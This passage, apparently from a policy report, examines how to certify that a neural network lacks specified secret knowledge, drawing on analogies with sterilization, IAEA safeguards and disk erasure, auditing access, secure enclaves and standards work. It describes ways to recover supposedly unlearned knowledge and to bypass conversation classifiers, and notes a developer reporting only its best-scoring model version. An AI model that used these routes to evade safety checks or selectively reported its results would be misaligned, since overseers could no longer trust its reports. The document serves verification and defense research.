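Waiting can also make up for weak detection. A country that relies on its reporting system normally needs ten years of precautions. WOAH gives this as the minimum for a 95 percent likelihood of freedom if the system has about a 30 percent chance of detecting the disease each year. The chance of missing it ten years in a row would be 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. This works only if each year brings a new chance of detection, as it does when the season and the animals change. Repeating the same attack on the same weights doesn't provide a new chance, although trying a newly invented attack each year might.

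Under the aquatic rules, a country also cannot declare itself free of a disease if it has vaccinated susceptible animals against it since the precautions began, presumably because vaccination can hide an infection by preventing its symptoms. Training a network to refuse questions can similarly hide knowledge, so a certifier could require testers to remove the refusals before testing, as OpenAI did in its worst-case test of gpt-oss.

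The required period also depends on where a disease can persist undetected. For African swine fever, WOAH's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* requires three years of surveillance and normally three years without a case. The case-free period can fall to 12 months if surveillance finds no evidence of the ticks that can carry the virus. Veterinarians know which ticks to look for, but researchers have no comparable list of places where a network might retain a fact.

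Under the aquatic rules, an outbreak ends a country's disease-free status. To regain it, the country has to investigate how the disease got in, correct its precautions and submit a new declaration.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep their promises to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors used to concentrate on the material and facilities that states declared. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states, the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA's strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

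The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) explains how the agency reaches this conclusion. The state must have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and an additional protocol in force. Analysts compare the state's reports with inspection results and other information, such as open publications, and must address every discrepancy. The IAEA can draw the broader conclusion if it finds no sign that the state diverted declared material, secretly produced or processed material at declared sites, or had undeclared material or activities elsewhere.

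In 2023, 136 states had both agreements in force. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 74 of them. For the other 62, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful activities, because it had not finished evaluating whether those states had undeclared material. Another 45 states had a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol. The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance about undeclared material in such states, so finding no sign of any would not be enough to certify its absence.

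A certifier of networks could most easily copy the way this system ties its claims to access. The broader the inspectors' access, the broader the claim that a clean result supports.

The IAEA acknowledges in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible. It sets targets for its checks, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity" of material (8 kilograms for most plutonium) within a given period. One example in the glossary is checking fresh fuel with a 50 percent chance of detecting gross defects. But the agency gives no percentage for its broader conclusion, which depends on its judgment of all the evidence, much as the 1 in 100 risk in the merrowite certificate depends on judgment.

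The IAEA reconsiders the conclusion every year, and states can lose it. For 2024, the agency drew the conclusion for Morocco for the first time, bringing the total to 75 states, according to its summary of that year's work. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the agency said it could no longer draw the conclusion for one state, which notes on a published copy identify as Libya.

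Ukraine had the broader conclusion for 2019 but not for 2023. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 either, because conditions outside the country's control prevented inspectors from verifying some material. The IAEA had found no sign of a proliferation concern there. A state can therefore lose the conclusion because inspectors lose access, even if there is no evidence that it broke the rules.

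Iran's case is more serious. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with three other countries, says that the IAEA could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material that it had been unable to verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A certificate for a network could likewise lapse if the developer stopped giving testers the access the original claim depended on.

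Nuclear material is easier to track than knowledge. It has mass, and making it suitable for weapons takes specialized facilities. IAEA analysts can identify plausible routes for a state to acquire a significant quantity, then plan checks along each. A certifier can list known ways to extract a recipe from a network, but an attacker may invent another, and anyone with the weights can work in private on an exact copy.

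### Erased disks

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) for erasing storage devices before an organization reuses or discards them. The current version replaced one from 2014. It describes sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". In the terms used for networks, this is a recovery claim with an attack budget.

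According to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch, a website about security rules, NIST's guidelines grade sanitization methods by the attacks they can withstand. "Clear" overwrites the storage that users can reach, which prevents casual retrieval. "Purge" is meant to defeat laboratory attacks, for example by cryptographic erase, which destroys the key to encrypted data. "Destroy" means shredding or burning the device. The same summary says sanitization works regardless of the attacker's effort, which contradicts NIST's definition. Readers of a certificate for a neural network could just as easily forget the level of attacker effort it covers.

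According to BitRaser's *What is Media Sanitization as per NIST?*, a software vendor's guide to the 2014 version, an organization chooses a grade based on how confidential the data is, whether it wants to reuse the device, and whether the device will leave its control. The organization then checks the result and documents it for auditors. The 2014 version included a sample certificate with spaces for the device's serial number, the method and tool, the type of check, and the name and signature of the person responsible.

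A certificate for a network could have similar entries, with the fingerprint of the weights in place of the serial number, but the erasure would be difficult. A disk keeps a file in particular places, so software can overwrite those places without changing other files, then read them back to confirm the change. The merrowite recipe is not stored in a separate place in the weights, so software cannot overwrite it alone or confirm that it is gone by reading the weights back.

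Even on a disk, simple overwriting can miss copies in spare areas that ordinary software cannot reach, which is one reason for the stronger grades. Unlearning that only changes a network's answers is like "clear", because it may stop an ordinary user but not someone who examines the weights. The closest equivalent of "purge" is possible with a limited memory language model, which keeps its facts in an outside database. If the company encrypted the merrowite entries and destroyed the key, nobody could read them, but any facts the network had also memorized would remain.

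### Which elements do neural networks lack?

The four practices combine most of the same elements in different ways.

| Element | Sterile products | Animal disease | Nuclear safeguards | Erased disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated tolerance | One item in a million | Design prevalence and confidence | Target probabilities of detection | A given level of effort |
| Validated process | Sterilization cycle | Precautions against introduction | Material accounting that inspectors verify | Clear, purge or destroy |
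| Test of known sensitivity | Spore strips | Diagnostic tests | Inspections with set detection rates | Reading back the disk |
| Continued surveillance | Records of every batch | Reporting of suspected cases | Yearly evaluation | Rarely needed |
| Withdrawal | Product recall | Loss of status after an outbreak | Conclusion not drawn again | Rarely needed |

A tolerance would be the easiest part to supply for a network. The merrowite certificate has one, but unlearning studies usually report how far a score fell without setting an acceptable limit in advance.

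The lack of a validated process is the most serious gap. Certifiers of sterilization and disk erasure rely mainly on the process and use tests only to confirm that it worked. Veterinarians and nuclear inspectors have less control over what they certify, but infections spread and nuclear material leaves physical evidence, so problems tend to become easier to find over time. Leftover knowledge in a large language model does not become easier to detect with time, and no process for removing a secret the model has already learned, short of retraining, has comparable support. Certification therefore has to depend almost entirely on tests.

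Those tests rarely have a known sensitivity. A veterinarian can make up for a weak test by sampling more animals, since each infected animal in the sample is another chance to detect the disease. A certifier has only one network, and if a test misses the recipe because of how the weights store it, the same test will probably miss it again.

Continued surveillance needs someone to receive the reports. WOAH's aquatic rules require that veterinarians and others who work with the animals have a legal duty to report suspected disease, and WOAH updates its website when a country that declared itself free has an outbreak. No comparable register exists for neural networks, so a researcher who recovers supposedly removed knowledge may publish a paper that the network's users never see.

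Withdrawal would be practical for a network that runs only on its owner's computers. For published weights, it could do little more than warn people who have copies and discourage further downloads.

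## Who could check the evidence, and what would they need to see?

The metals company wants to release its network, so it has a reason to stop testing as soon as the results look good and to leave out the tests that failed. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public chatbot ranking and published the result of the best one. Anyone who saw only that result could not allow for the other 26. An outside reviewer could discover such omissions only with enough access.

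In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of audit for the most advanced AI developers. At the lowest, auditors work for a few weeks, rely heavily on what the company tells them, and would miss abilities that only sophisticated methods bring out. The second takes months and can catch a company that reports only its favorable results. The top two are meant to catch deliberate deception, and neither is feasible yet. Very roughly, the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the top two several million dollars a year. These audits would cover much more than one claim about one network. Still, the merrowite certificate assumes an attacker with three months, and a reviewer with three weeks could not reproduce that attack.

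### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who can only send queries can run sets of questions and write attacks by hand. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that fine-tuning and probes require more access. Developers can provide it through what the paper calls de facto white-box access, which lets auditors run any procedure on the network through the developer's computers but not copy the weights.

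*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit and carries less risk than stronger access. It also discusses when stronger access is necessary. To certify that a model lacks specific knowledge, a reviewer needs at least as much access as the attackers the claim covers, including access to the weights if the owner plans to publish them.

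The reviewer also needs networks that the company will never release, including the original from before unlearning, a version without trained refusals and, if one exists, a reference model. If an attack fails on the unlearned network, the reviewer can try it on the original to check that the attack works at all.

Training and removal records matter because nobody can tell from finished weights which data produced them. The reviewer would want the list of training documents, the filter's log and the settings used for unlearning. Even for a recovery claim, these records help the reviewer estimate, before testing, how likely the model is to contain the recipe. Companies often keep training data confidential, but a reviewer may not have to read it all. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes how the nonprofit used its software with the research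 group EleutherAI to let outsiders investigate a private training dataset without exposing sensitive contents. A reviewer could use a similar system to count the documents that mention merrowite, though the count would be worthless if the company supplied the wrong dataset.

The test results should cover every version of the network and every attack, including attacks that succeeded. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, which makes omissions easier to spot. They also want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected. An auditor without that freedom may only repeat tests that the developer already knows the network will pass. They say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against the company.

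### The secrecy problem

A reviewer has to know the merrowite recipe to recognize it in the network's answers. The company could show that one recipe to a single trusted person. But checking for all of an agency's nuclear secrets would require a complete list of them, which might be more dangerous than the network itself.

A vague description of the prohibited knowledge is safer to share, but it makes the certificate harder to test. If the certificate covers only "information useful for designing a nuclear weapon", testers would disagree about whether an answer on ordinary nuclear physics counts. The test results may also be secret, because the log of a successful attack contains the information the network revealed. If testers retrain a copy of the network on some of the secrets, that copy becomes secret too.

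An issuer could give the full knowledge specification to cleared reviewers and publish only its general subject, the number of items and a cryptographic fingerprint. If the issuer later changed the specification, it would no longer match the fingerprint. Everyone else would have to trust the reviewers' judgment that the specification covers the right things.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to test a network publicly without publishing the correct answers. Experts write questions and put each answer through a hash function, which turns text into a code that is infeasible to reverse. They publish the questions and the codes. A tester puts the network's answer through the same function and checks whether the codes match, so only someone who already has an answer can find out whether it is right.

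The main weakness is that an attacker could guess the answer. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow function that takes one core of an ordinary processor about a minute per guess. But there are only 36 ways to divide ten parts among three metals, so an attacker who knew which metals merrowite contains could try them all in 36 minutes. If the answer also had to include the temperature (in steps of 10 degrees from 500 to 1,000), the time (1 to 12 hours) and one of four cooling liquids, there would be 88,128 possibilities. Trying them all would take 61 days on one core but only 15 hours on a hundred. The attacker could save time by having the network rank the guesses.

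The match must also be exact. "Seven parts copper" and "70 percent copper" produce different codes, so a network could give the right recipe and still fail to match. The method suits obscure answers with one standard form, such as the formal name of a chemical.

### What the Anthropic and NNSA classifier tested

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has worked with NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, despite similar restrictions. From April 2024, NNSA tested in a top secret environment whether people could use Claude to help develop nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

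After a year of this testing, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. According to Anthropic, NNSA had to withhold classified information, and Anthropic had to withhold its users' data. NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic could see, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.

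Anthropic and NNSA used synthetic prompts to test the classifier without exposing either side's data. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples supplied by NNSA, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Some were about weapons development and others were harmless. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

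In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts must have been about weapons. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 percent by the 3/n rule.

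The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic. For example, it flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool identified these conversations as harmless after reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

These results don't show what Claude's weights contain. The classifier classifies conversations, so its score on the synthetic prompts would have been the same however many warhead designs Claude knew. Anyone who obtained the weights could also run them without the classifier. A model might help a weapons project with knowledge that is not secret, so Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, goes too far in arguing that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. But the classifier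 doesn't show whether Claude has those secrets, which a certificate of absence would have to establish.

The two organizations' method of sharing information would also be only partly useful for a certificate. A list of warning signs can leave out the answers because a filter only has to detect a worrying subject. For merrowite, "asks how to make the company's unreleased alloys" would be enough to flag a question but would not help a tester judge whether "seven parts copper" is correct. NNSA's earlier testing is a closer model because its experts could judge Claude's answers themselves.

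### Testing without exchanging secrets

*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (NIST, 2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced AI. The two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. NIST says the research will inform voluntary standards. The March announcement reports no results.

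Google DeepMind has since tried OpenMined's software on one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, report that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. The evaluators were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing. AVERI used unpublished questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons. The questions covered chemical, biological, nuclear and other hazards.

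The pilot used a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory and signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint and approve the code, then send in the encrypted weights and questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and that Google's own services verified the signed report. AVERI accepted these limitations, but a more suspicious reviewer might not.

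An enclave would let a reviewer test the merrowite network without showing the company any new questions, and would tie the results to the weights that ran. It would work best with a fixed set of questions, because in adaptive red-teaming both sides would have to approve new code each time the testers changed an attack. Approval was already the slow part of a 2024 trial by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, which used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of biology data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole trial took 28 minutes, including just over one minute to move the files and run the test.

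An agency would also have to decide whether it could put a classified specification on such a machine. Using an enclave does not make the test more accurate, so a test that misses 10 percent of hidden facts will still miss 10 percent when run inside one.

### Comparing the possible reviewers

The table compares four kinds of reviewer for a certificate about classified knowledge.

| Reviewer | Clearance | Skill | Independence | Who pays |
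|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government weapons laboratories | Yes | Expert in the secrets, with growing AI experience | Poor if they built or use the network | Government |
| AI security institutes | Possible, as government bodies | Strong in testing AI | Good, but they need developers to grant access | Government |
| Accredited private auditors | Rare | Varies | At risk if the developer chooses them | Usually the developer |
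| Academics | Rare | Strong in new methods of attack | Usually good, unless a developer funds them | Universities and grants |

The weapons laboratories are the only candidate reviewers that already know the secrets, but they also work with AI companies. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a federal push for such partnerships. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models, which would make it an awkward reviewer of them, and none of the three laboratories that built Chandler could review it independently.

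AI security institutes have more experience testing networks. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate those companies' models before release. An institute that depends on such agreements may find it hard to insist on access that a developer doesn't want to give.

Private auditors have a more familiar conflict of interest. Even if their fee does not depend on the result, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, they may expect a favorable report to bring more work. Auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. That limit would be hard to meet because there are so few advanced AI developers to audit. Many of the experts also own shares in those companies.

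Academics devised many of the attacks covered earlier, but they need to publish, and a classified review would usually prevent that. A mixed team therefore seems more realistic than any single reviewer. Weapons scientists could write the specification and judge the answers, an institute's staff could run the attacks, and academics could develop new attacks on public networks with invented secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole.

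### What accreditation would presuppose

Accreditation is a formal check that a reviewer is competent. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories, which must show that their methods are valid for the intended use, evaluate the uncertainty of their results and, where possible, compare those results with other laboratories' results. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17065, applies to organizations that certify products. They must judge each product against written requirements, and the people who evaluate a product cannot also decide whether to certify it.

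A laboratory could probably meet the first standard for a narrow test, such as asking a network 3,000 fixed questions under stated settings. An extraction test would need a known sensitivity, and different laboratories would have to get similar results from the same network. That may be difficult, since UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports from joint exercises with other countries that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Accreditors could give several laboratories the same network with planted recipes, as in the auditing exercises described earlier, and compare how many each one finds. They could also assess adaptive red-teaming this way, which follows no fixed procedure.

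Under ISO/IEC 17065, an accredited certifier needs written requirements to certify a network against, and nobody has published any for showing that a network lacks specific knowledge. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria even for audits of advanced AI as a whole.

### Would the Illinois audits cover a claim of absence?

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work. To protect secrets,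 the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on site and may forbid note-taking.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include publishing and following its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require the auditor to test what a model knows. If a developer commits in its plan to verifying that its models lack certain weapons knowledge, the auditor would have to check that it did so, but if it commits only to filtering conversations, the auditor would check the filter.

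A separate provision forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It could apply to a false claim that a model lacks the knowledge to help make a nuclear weapon. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that sincerely relied on weak tests might not be liable. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, so the law would probably not apply to NNSA's use of its own networks.

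### One file, for a limited time

A reviewer should calculate the fingerprint of the weights from the file that was tested, and anyone who receives the network should recalculate it. People who use a network through a website have no file to check. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how an enclave can sign a record of the software it has loaded, and a similar signature could let users confirm that the answers come from the certified weights.

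Brundage and colleagues recommend that certificates lapse after any material change, but they note that the field has not agreed on what counts as material. For a claim of absence, the safest rule is that any change to the weights voids the certificate, including compression, which can partly restore removed knowledge. The issuer could test the usual compressed versions at the same time and list their fingerprints too. Developers also often adjust a network with a small add-on file of extra weights, which leaves the original file unchanged, so the certificate should state that it covers the original file used alone.

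A certificate needs an expiry date because extraction methods can improve quickly. Li and colleagues published the unlearning method RMU in 2024, and later that year Deeb and Roger found that retraining could undo much of its effect. A twelve-month certificate based on RMU's first results would have become unreliable long before it expired. For this reason, the merrowite certificate also lapses when someone publishes a stronger attack.

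To renew a certificate, the reviewer would run newer attacks on the same file. Measuring how well those attacks work requires the original network, the reference model and the planted facts, so someone has to keep them all. But the original network still contains the secret, and storing it for years gives someone another chance to steal it.

Withdrawing a certificate early also carries a risk if the weights are public. Everyone with a copy would learn from the notice that the network may contain the secret and that someone may have found a way to extract it. A certificate that expires on schedule reveals much less. A reviewer who recovered the merrowite recipe could tell the company privately and let the certificate expire, but until then others would rely on a claim the reviewer knew to be false.

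## Why has no standards body written such a standard?

An accredited certifier would need written requirements to certify a network against. Several organizations, including NIST, ISO/IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), have published or begun work on related subjects. ISO/IEC is the label for computing standards written jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Their closest public documents do not set out what evidence would show that a network lacks specified knowledge. Another committee may have started a project that has attracted little notice, and a government may have a classified standard.

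### What the nearest documents cover

NIST's main publication on attacks against AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), catalogs attacks and defenses and is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. It covers exact and approximate unlearning and warns that attackers can still extract supposedly unlearned data. It also describes privacy audits that use planted examples, called canaries, as positive controls. A certificate has to state how much risk is acceptable, but the publication makes no recommendation on this because the answer depends on the application.

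NIST's guidance on testing is newer and narrower. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on tests that software runs and grades. NIST says consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge" and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. In July, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published a companion guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results, the two subjects a certificate of absence would depend on most. It does cover elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. The guide warns that evaluators who do this badly may underestimate the model, and in a test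 for absence that mistake makes a network look safer than it is.

Other NIST projects could each supply a part of such a standard. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announced a report on the statistical validity of benchmark results. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a program that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. The *Guidelines* (2024) page of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, lists draft guidelines for developers on managing the risk that people will misuse their models. CAISI also coordinates national security tests of models' abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), but these tests look for dangerous abilities rather than particular secrets.

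In February 2026, ISO/IEC registered a project for technical specification 25569, *Implementation guidance on de-identification of data used in Machine Learning*. De-identification removes the details that connect a record to a person. The project's stated scope covers methods developers can use while building a model, but not testing the finished network.

The closest project is ISO/IEC 25959, on applying "attack potential" to deep learning. The idea comes from the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. Evaluators score an attack by the time it takes, the attackers' expertise, what they must know about the product, their opportunity to access it and the equipment they use. The total score places the attack in a grade, from basic to beyond high. The evaluators then judge whether the product resists attackers up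 to the grade required for its certificate. For example, a smart card may pass for most uses if breaking it takes a team of experts six months and custom equipment.

This is an attack budget in another form, and the merrowite certificate's three months and two specialists would fit into it easily. The attacker's data fits less well, and because that data can determine whether retraining works, a scale for neural networks would probably need to score it separately. The scale also rates only attacks that someone has thought of.

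Work on 25959 is at an early stage. In the *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026), the responsible working group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, called for experts to contribute further attack scenarios by May and comments on a draft by the end of July. The group also asked for a first draft of a newer project, ISO/IEC 26160, which would extend the Common Criteria and its evaluation method to AI functions. None of these decisions concerns unlearning, but if 26160 succeeds, a Common Criteria evaluation could include "does not reveal the specified knowledge" as a security requirement.

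ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify such organizations. Both are easy to mistake for the missing standard, but a 42001 certificate covers a company's management, not the contents of its network's weights. The metals company could hold a valid certificate even if its network output the merrowite recipe for anyone who asked.

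ITU's *Machine learning standardization roadmap* (2025) covers standards work by ITU study groups, two ISO/IEC committees and the World Wide Web Consortium. Its chapter on standards organizations has no entry for the ISO/IEC security committee that runs 25959, the closest project, so a planner who relied on that chapter could overlook it.

### A legal test without a number

European privacy law already contains a similar test. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The answer matters because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. If a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data but then shows that the model is anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect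 whether running it is lawful.

EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, since training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is insignificantly likely that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. In the terms used for certificates, this test combines a recovery claim with a disclosure claim. Because the test applies to each person separately, a low average likelihood is not enough if one person's data is exposed.

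In judging these likelihoods, authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB lists factors that read like an attack budget without the figures:

- the characteristics of the training data, the model and the training procedure
- the setting in which the developer releases or uses the model
- the other information an attacker could obtain, and the time and money needed to obtain it
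- current technology and its expected development

A model that anyone can download may therefore need more resistance to attack than one that only employees can use. Measures that change a model's outputs may reduce leaks through queries, but the EDPB recognizes that they may do nothing against someone who has the model itself. It also tells authorities that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

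The developer has to prove the claim. The EDPB wants the developer's records to show who tested the model, when, how, to what extent and with what results, and to include metrics for how likely re-identification is. If an authority cannot confirm from the evidence that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has not met its legal duty to demonstrate compliance. A standard for weapons secrets could sensibly place the same burden of proof on the developer.

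The EDPB does not specify what probability is insignificant, which measure of re-identification to use, how sensitive a test must be or how confident an authority must be in the result. If a developer reported 3,000 clean answers, and therefore an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the disclosure rate, one national authority could accept that limit and another could reject it, both citing the same opinion. Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, told Euronews (2024) that drawing so fine a distinction was unrealistic and that the authorities' wide discretion could lead to inconsistent enforcement. The technology industry group CCIA also asked for more legal clarity.

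The EDPB returned to the subject in July 2026 with a draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), that covers both datasets and AI models. Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls it the first major update to the European guidance in over a decade. Public consultation ran until October 30. The draft still requires the likelihood of identification to be "insignificant in reality" and sets no numerical threshold, but it explains more fully how to assess that likelihood.

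One method it suggests resembles comparison with a reference model. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without one person's records, and A the anonymization process. An assessor tries to infer something about that person from A(D) and then from A(D′). If the inference works equally well from both, it comes from information about people in general and does not count against the developer. This rule is reasonable for privacy but too lenient for a secret because a network could pass and still output the merrowite recipe, as with any influence claim.

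The draft also treats an attack as effective only if its results are reliable enough to act on. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of a large organization's employees, but the attack fails because only one inference is right and there is no way to tell which. By the same reasoning, a network that produced fifty plausible recipes for merrowite, one of them correct, might pass. But a rival with a furnace could test all fifty, so a standard for technical secrets would have to account for how easily an attacker can check a guess.

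The EDPB advises organizations to repeat their assessments periodically and to allow a safety margin, because re-identification tends to get easier. It expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost further. It also warns against ruling out an attack for lack of a motive, since motives are hard to establish and can change.

### Explanations with documents behind them

The well-documented disagreement over what unlearning means may delay a standard, but cannot by itself prevent one. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, cites the usual definition of a standard as a document that rests on consensus and that a recognized body approves. Researchers have no such consensus on the meaning of unlearning. But standards committees routinely settle vocabulary, and one could choose the recovery claim and define it.

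The lack of validated measurement is a more serious obstacle. Under the definition Lane quotes, standards should be based on the "consolidated results of science, technology, and experience", and no such results support tests for the absence of knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues write that, without reliable benchmarks, results in their field are routinely impossible to compare, and that new defenses often look very strong until someone tries an unforeseen attack. They discuss defenses against manipulated inputs and training data, but unlearning has had much the same problems. Lane also repeats an earlier NIST finding that relatively few projects in ISO/IEC's main AI committee have focused on measurement.

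A standards committee that adopted a mathematical guarantee would still have to choose ε, which sets the guarantee's strength. Vassilev and colleagues report that the 2020 US census data release used differential privacy with ε = 19.61. In the inequality used for certified unlearning, that value would allow an outcome to be up to about 330 million (e^19.61) times as likely as it would otherwise have been. Actual protection may be much better, since these calculations often assume the worst case. Still, an organization that also needs useful results can end up with a value far above those in research papers, such as the ε = 1 used by Koloskova and colleagues.

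Reaching consensus is also slow. Projects in the security working group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, follow tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months. At its March meeting, the group asked for nine more months for one document so that experts could discuss technical issues, and planned to publish its revision of a 2022 standard in March 2029. Attacks on unlearning develop much faster. Researchers could reverse much of RMU's effect less than a year after it appeared, while a 36-month standards project started on the same day would still be unfinished.

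However, slowness explains only why no detailed test method exists. The EDPB had a legal deadline and adopted its opinion about three months after the Irish request. It could do so partly because it told authorities to take account of the state of the art instead of fixing a permanent list of attacks. A technical committee could do something similar by standardizing the procedure and letting a smaller group update the attacks.

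### Explanations that are inferences

The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. ISO/IEC committees are international (the editors named for project 25959 come from Japan, the United States, South Korea and China), so their members could not exchange lists of nuclear secrets or logs of successful attempts to extract them. But they would not need to, because researchers can develop and compare tests using invented facts. Secrecy better explains why an agency with its own internal standard would not publish it.

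Fear of liability is another plausible explanation. The harm from a wrong certificate could far exceed the certifier's fee. Existing documents do avoid taking on legal responsibility. Vassilev and colleagues state that their report creates no legal requirement or defense, and the EDPB leaves the burden of proof with the developer. Such provisions are normal, though, so they are weak evidence that liability stopped anyone from writing a standard. Liability could even create demand for one, since a developer facing a lawsuit would like to show that it had followed recognized rules.

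There may also be too few buyers. Companies in every industry hold personal data, so guidance on de-identifying it has a large audience. A certificate that a model lacks state secrets would interest weapons agencies, a few laboratories and the largest AI developers. Lane describes American standards-setting as led by the private sector, so a project would depend heavily on companies seeing enough benefit to send experts. The demand is also recent, because NNSA's and the Pentagon's plans to train on classified data became public in late 2025 and 2026.

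The most convincing of these inferred explanations is that agencies have a simpler option. An agency that trains a network on secrets can treat the weights as secret too, run them in an accredited data center and give access only to people with the right clearance. The Pentagon and NNSA are both building secure facilities of this kind. An agency can also keep the secrets in a separate library. If it never releases the network, it does not need to certify it for release. This option works less well when a whole department shares one network, or when laboratories want to pass weights to partners who are not allowed to see the underlying data.

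Privacy law offers a rough check on these explanations. Personal data is a problem for thousands of companies, most of it is not classified, and many developers cannot restrict access to their models because they sell it to the public. If secrecy, a small market or the option of restricting access were the main obstacle, European authorities should by now have a numerical test for whether a model is anonymous. The EDPB has addressed the question twice in two years without setting one. Measurement would therefore probably still be difficult even if every weapons agency asked for a standard.

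### Would an early standard do more harm than good?

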